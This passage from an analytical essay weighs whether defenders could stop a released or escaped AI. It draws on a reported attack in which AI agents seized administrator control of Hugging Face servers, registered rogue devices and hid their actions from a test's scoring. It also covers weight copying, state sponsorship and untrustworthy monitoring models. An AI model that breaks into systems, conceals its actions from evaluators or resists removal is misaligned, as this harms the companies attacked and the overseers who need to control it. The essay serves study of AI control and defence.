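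Outsiders would also have less evidence to work with. OpenAI can read its agents' reasoning because it runs the models, but other defenders see only what the agents do to them, as Hugging Face did. The agents were also careless about being traced. Hugging Face found the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its investigation, and most of the agents' efforts at concealment were meant to fool the test's scoring. Someone who released an AI deliberately could hide the source better and would have no reason to come forward.

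A state could refuse to switch the AI off. Gruetzemacher's Class 1 measures depend on the authorities being able to reach the data centres, but here the authorities would be protecting them. Other countries could block the state's internet traffic, which would hamper the AI but not stop it from designing weapons inside the country. To shut it down, they would have to use sabotage or force. Other countries might also mistake an accident for an attack. Schneier thinks the Hugging Face attack would have caused an international crisis if the models behind it had been Chinese. A government that had released an AI on purpose could also use the new US-China incident channel to claim that the release was an accident.

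Publication creates a different problem, because people can copy the weights faster than anyone can remove them. Suppose 1,000 copies exist, each is duplicated once a week, and defenders then delete a fixed share of the total. If they delete 60% each week, the last copy disappears after about 31 weeks. If they delete 40%, there are about 6,200 copies after ten weeks. The number falls only if defenders delete more than half each week, which would require finding copies on private drives. They would do better to concentrate on the data centres able to run many copies, and accept that some would survive on a smaller scale.

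A deliberate release can also be easier to reverse than an escape. A company that launches a model without realizing it is misaligned does so in public, knows where its servers are, and has good reason to withdraw the model once it sees the danger, as OpenAI did with its flawed GPT-4o update. Stopping the AI is hardest when the releaser won't cooperate, or can no longer withdraw the model because they have published its weights.

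### Could defenders outmatch the AI?

Even an AI with few copies might be impossible to stop if it were much more capable than its opponents. It could find flaws faster than they fixed them, persuade hosts to protect it, or do irreversible harm before anyone switched it off. Closing every data centre would not stop an engineered virus that was already spreading. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes controls on equipment for making dangerous organisms. Other precautions would rely on limits that intelligence can't get round. Power stations could have physical off switches, and robots could be made to stop working unless people regularly renewed their permission. A state that released an AI could renew the permission itself, so these measures would work best against an AI without government support.

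The agents at Hugging Face were strong attackers by human standards. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator control of several groups of servers. They used one credential to register their own devices on the company's private network 181 times, and they rebuilt their tools whenever a temporary machine disappeared.

Ordinary defences still stopped the agents in places. The agents twice failed to enter the main production database because it accepted connections only from approved addresses, and another control blocked their attempt to run code through the company's software-building system. The weaknesses they exploited were familiar, such as passwords that gave too much access. SANS, which trains security staff, recommends planting fake passwords and servers, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones and reveal their presence by using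 them.

The agents were also poor at surviving. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted a note saying that the password no longer worked. An AI whose goal was to stay free would probably have prepared other ways to get back in, so the removal of these agents is only weak evidence that defenders could remove such an AI.

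Defenders would need AI of their own to keep up, and they might not be able to trust it. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The researchers found no sign that it had lied, but could not rule it out. If the released AI were the most capable in the world, defenders would have to use either a weaker model or another copy of the same one, which would probably have the same faults and might help the released AI.

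People could probably stop a model like those in the July attack if it ran in a few known data centres whose owners were willing to act. There is much less reason to be confident about stopping the stronger models that companies have kept private, some of which their own staff describe as hard to control. Nobody has yet had to remove an AI that was trying to survive and had people helping it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one.

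A released AI that defenders can't beat at first may lose its advantage. If developers have better models within a year, and those models are aligned, a released AI that hasn't improved will face stronger opponents every month. It would have to do its damage early or obtain enough chips and researchers to build a successor. A government with a large data centre could make the second option possible, but a thief with a few hundred chips could not.
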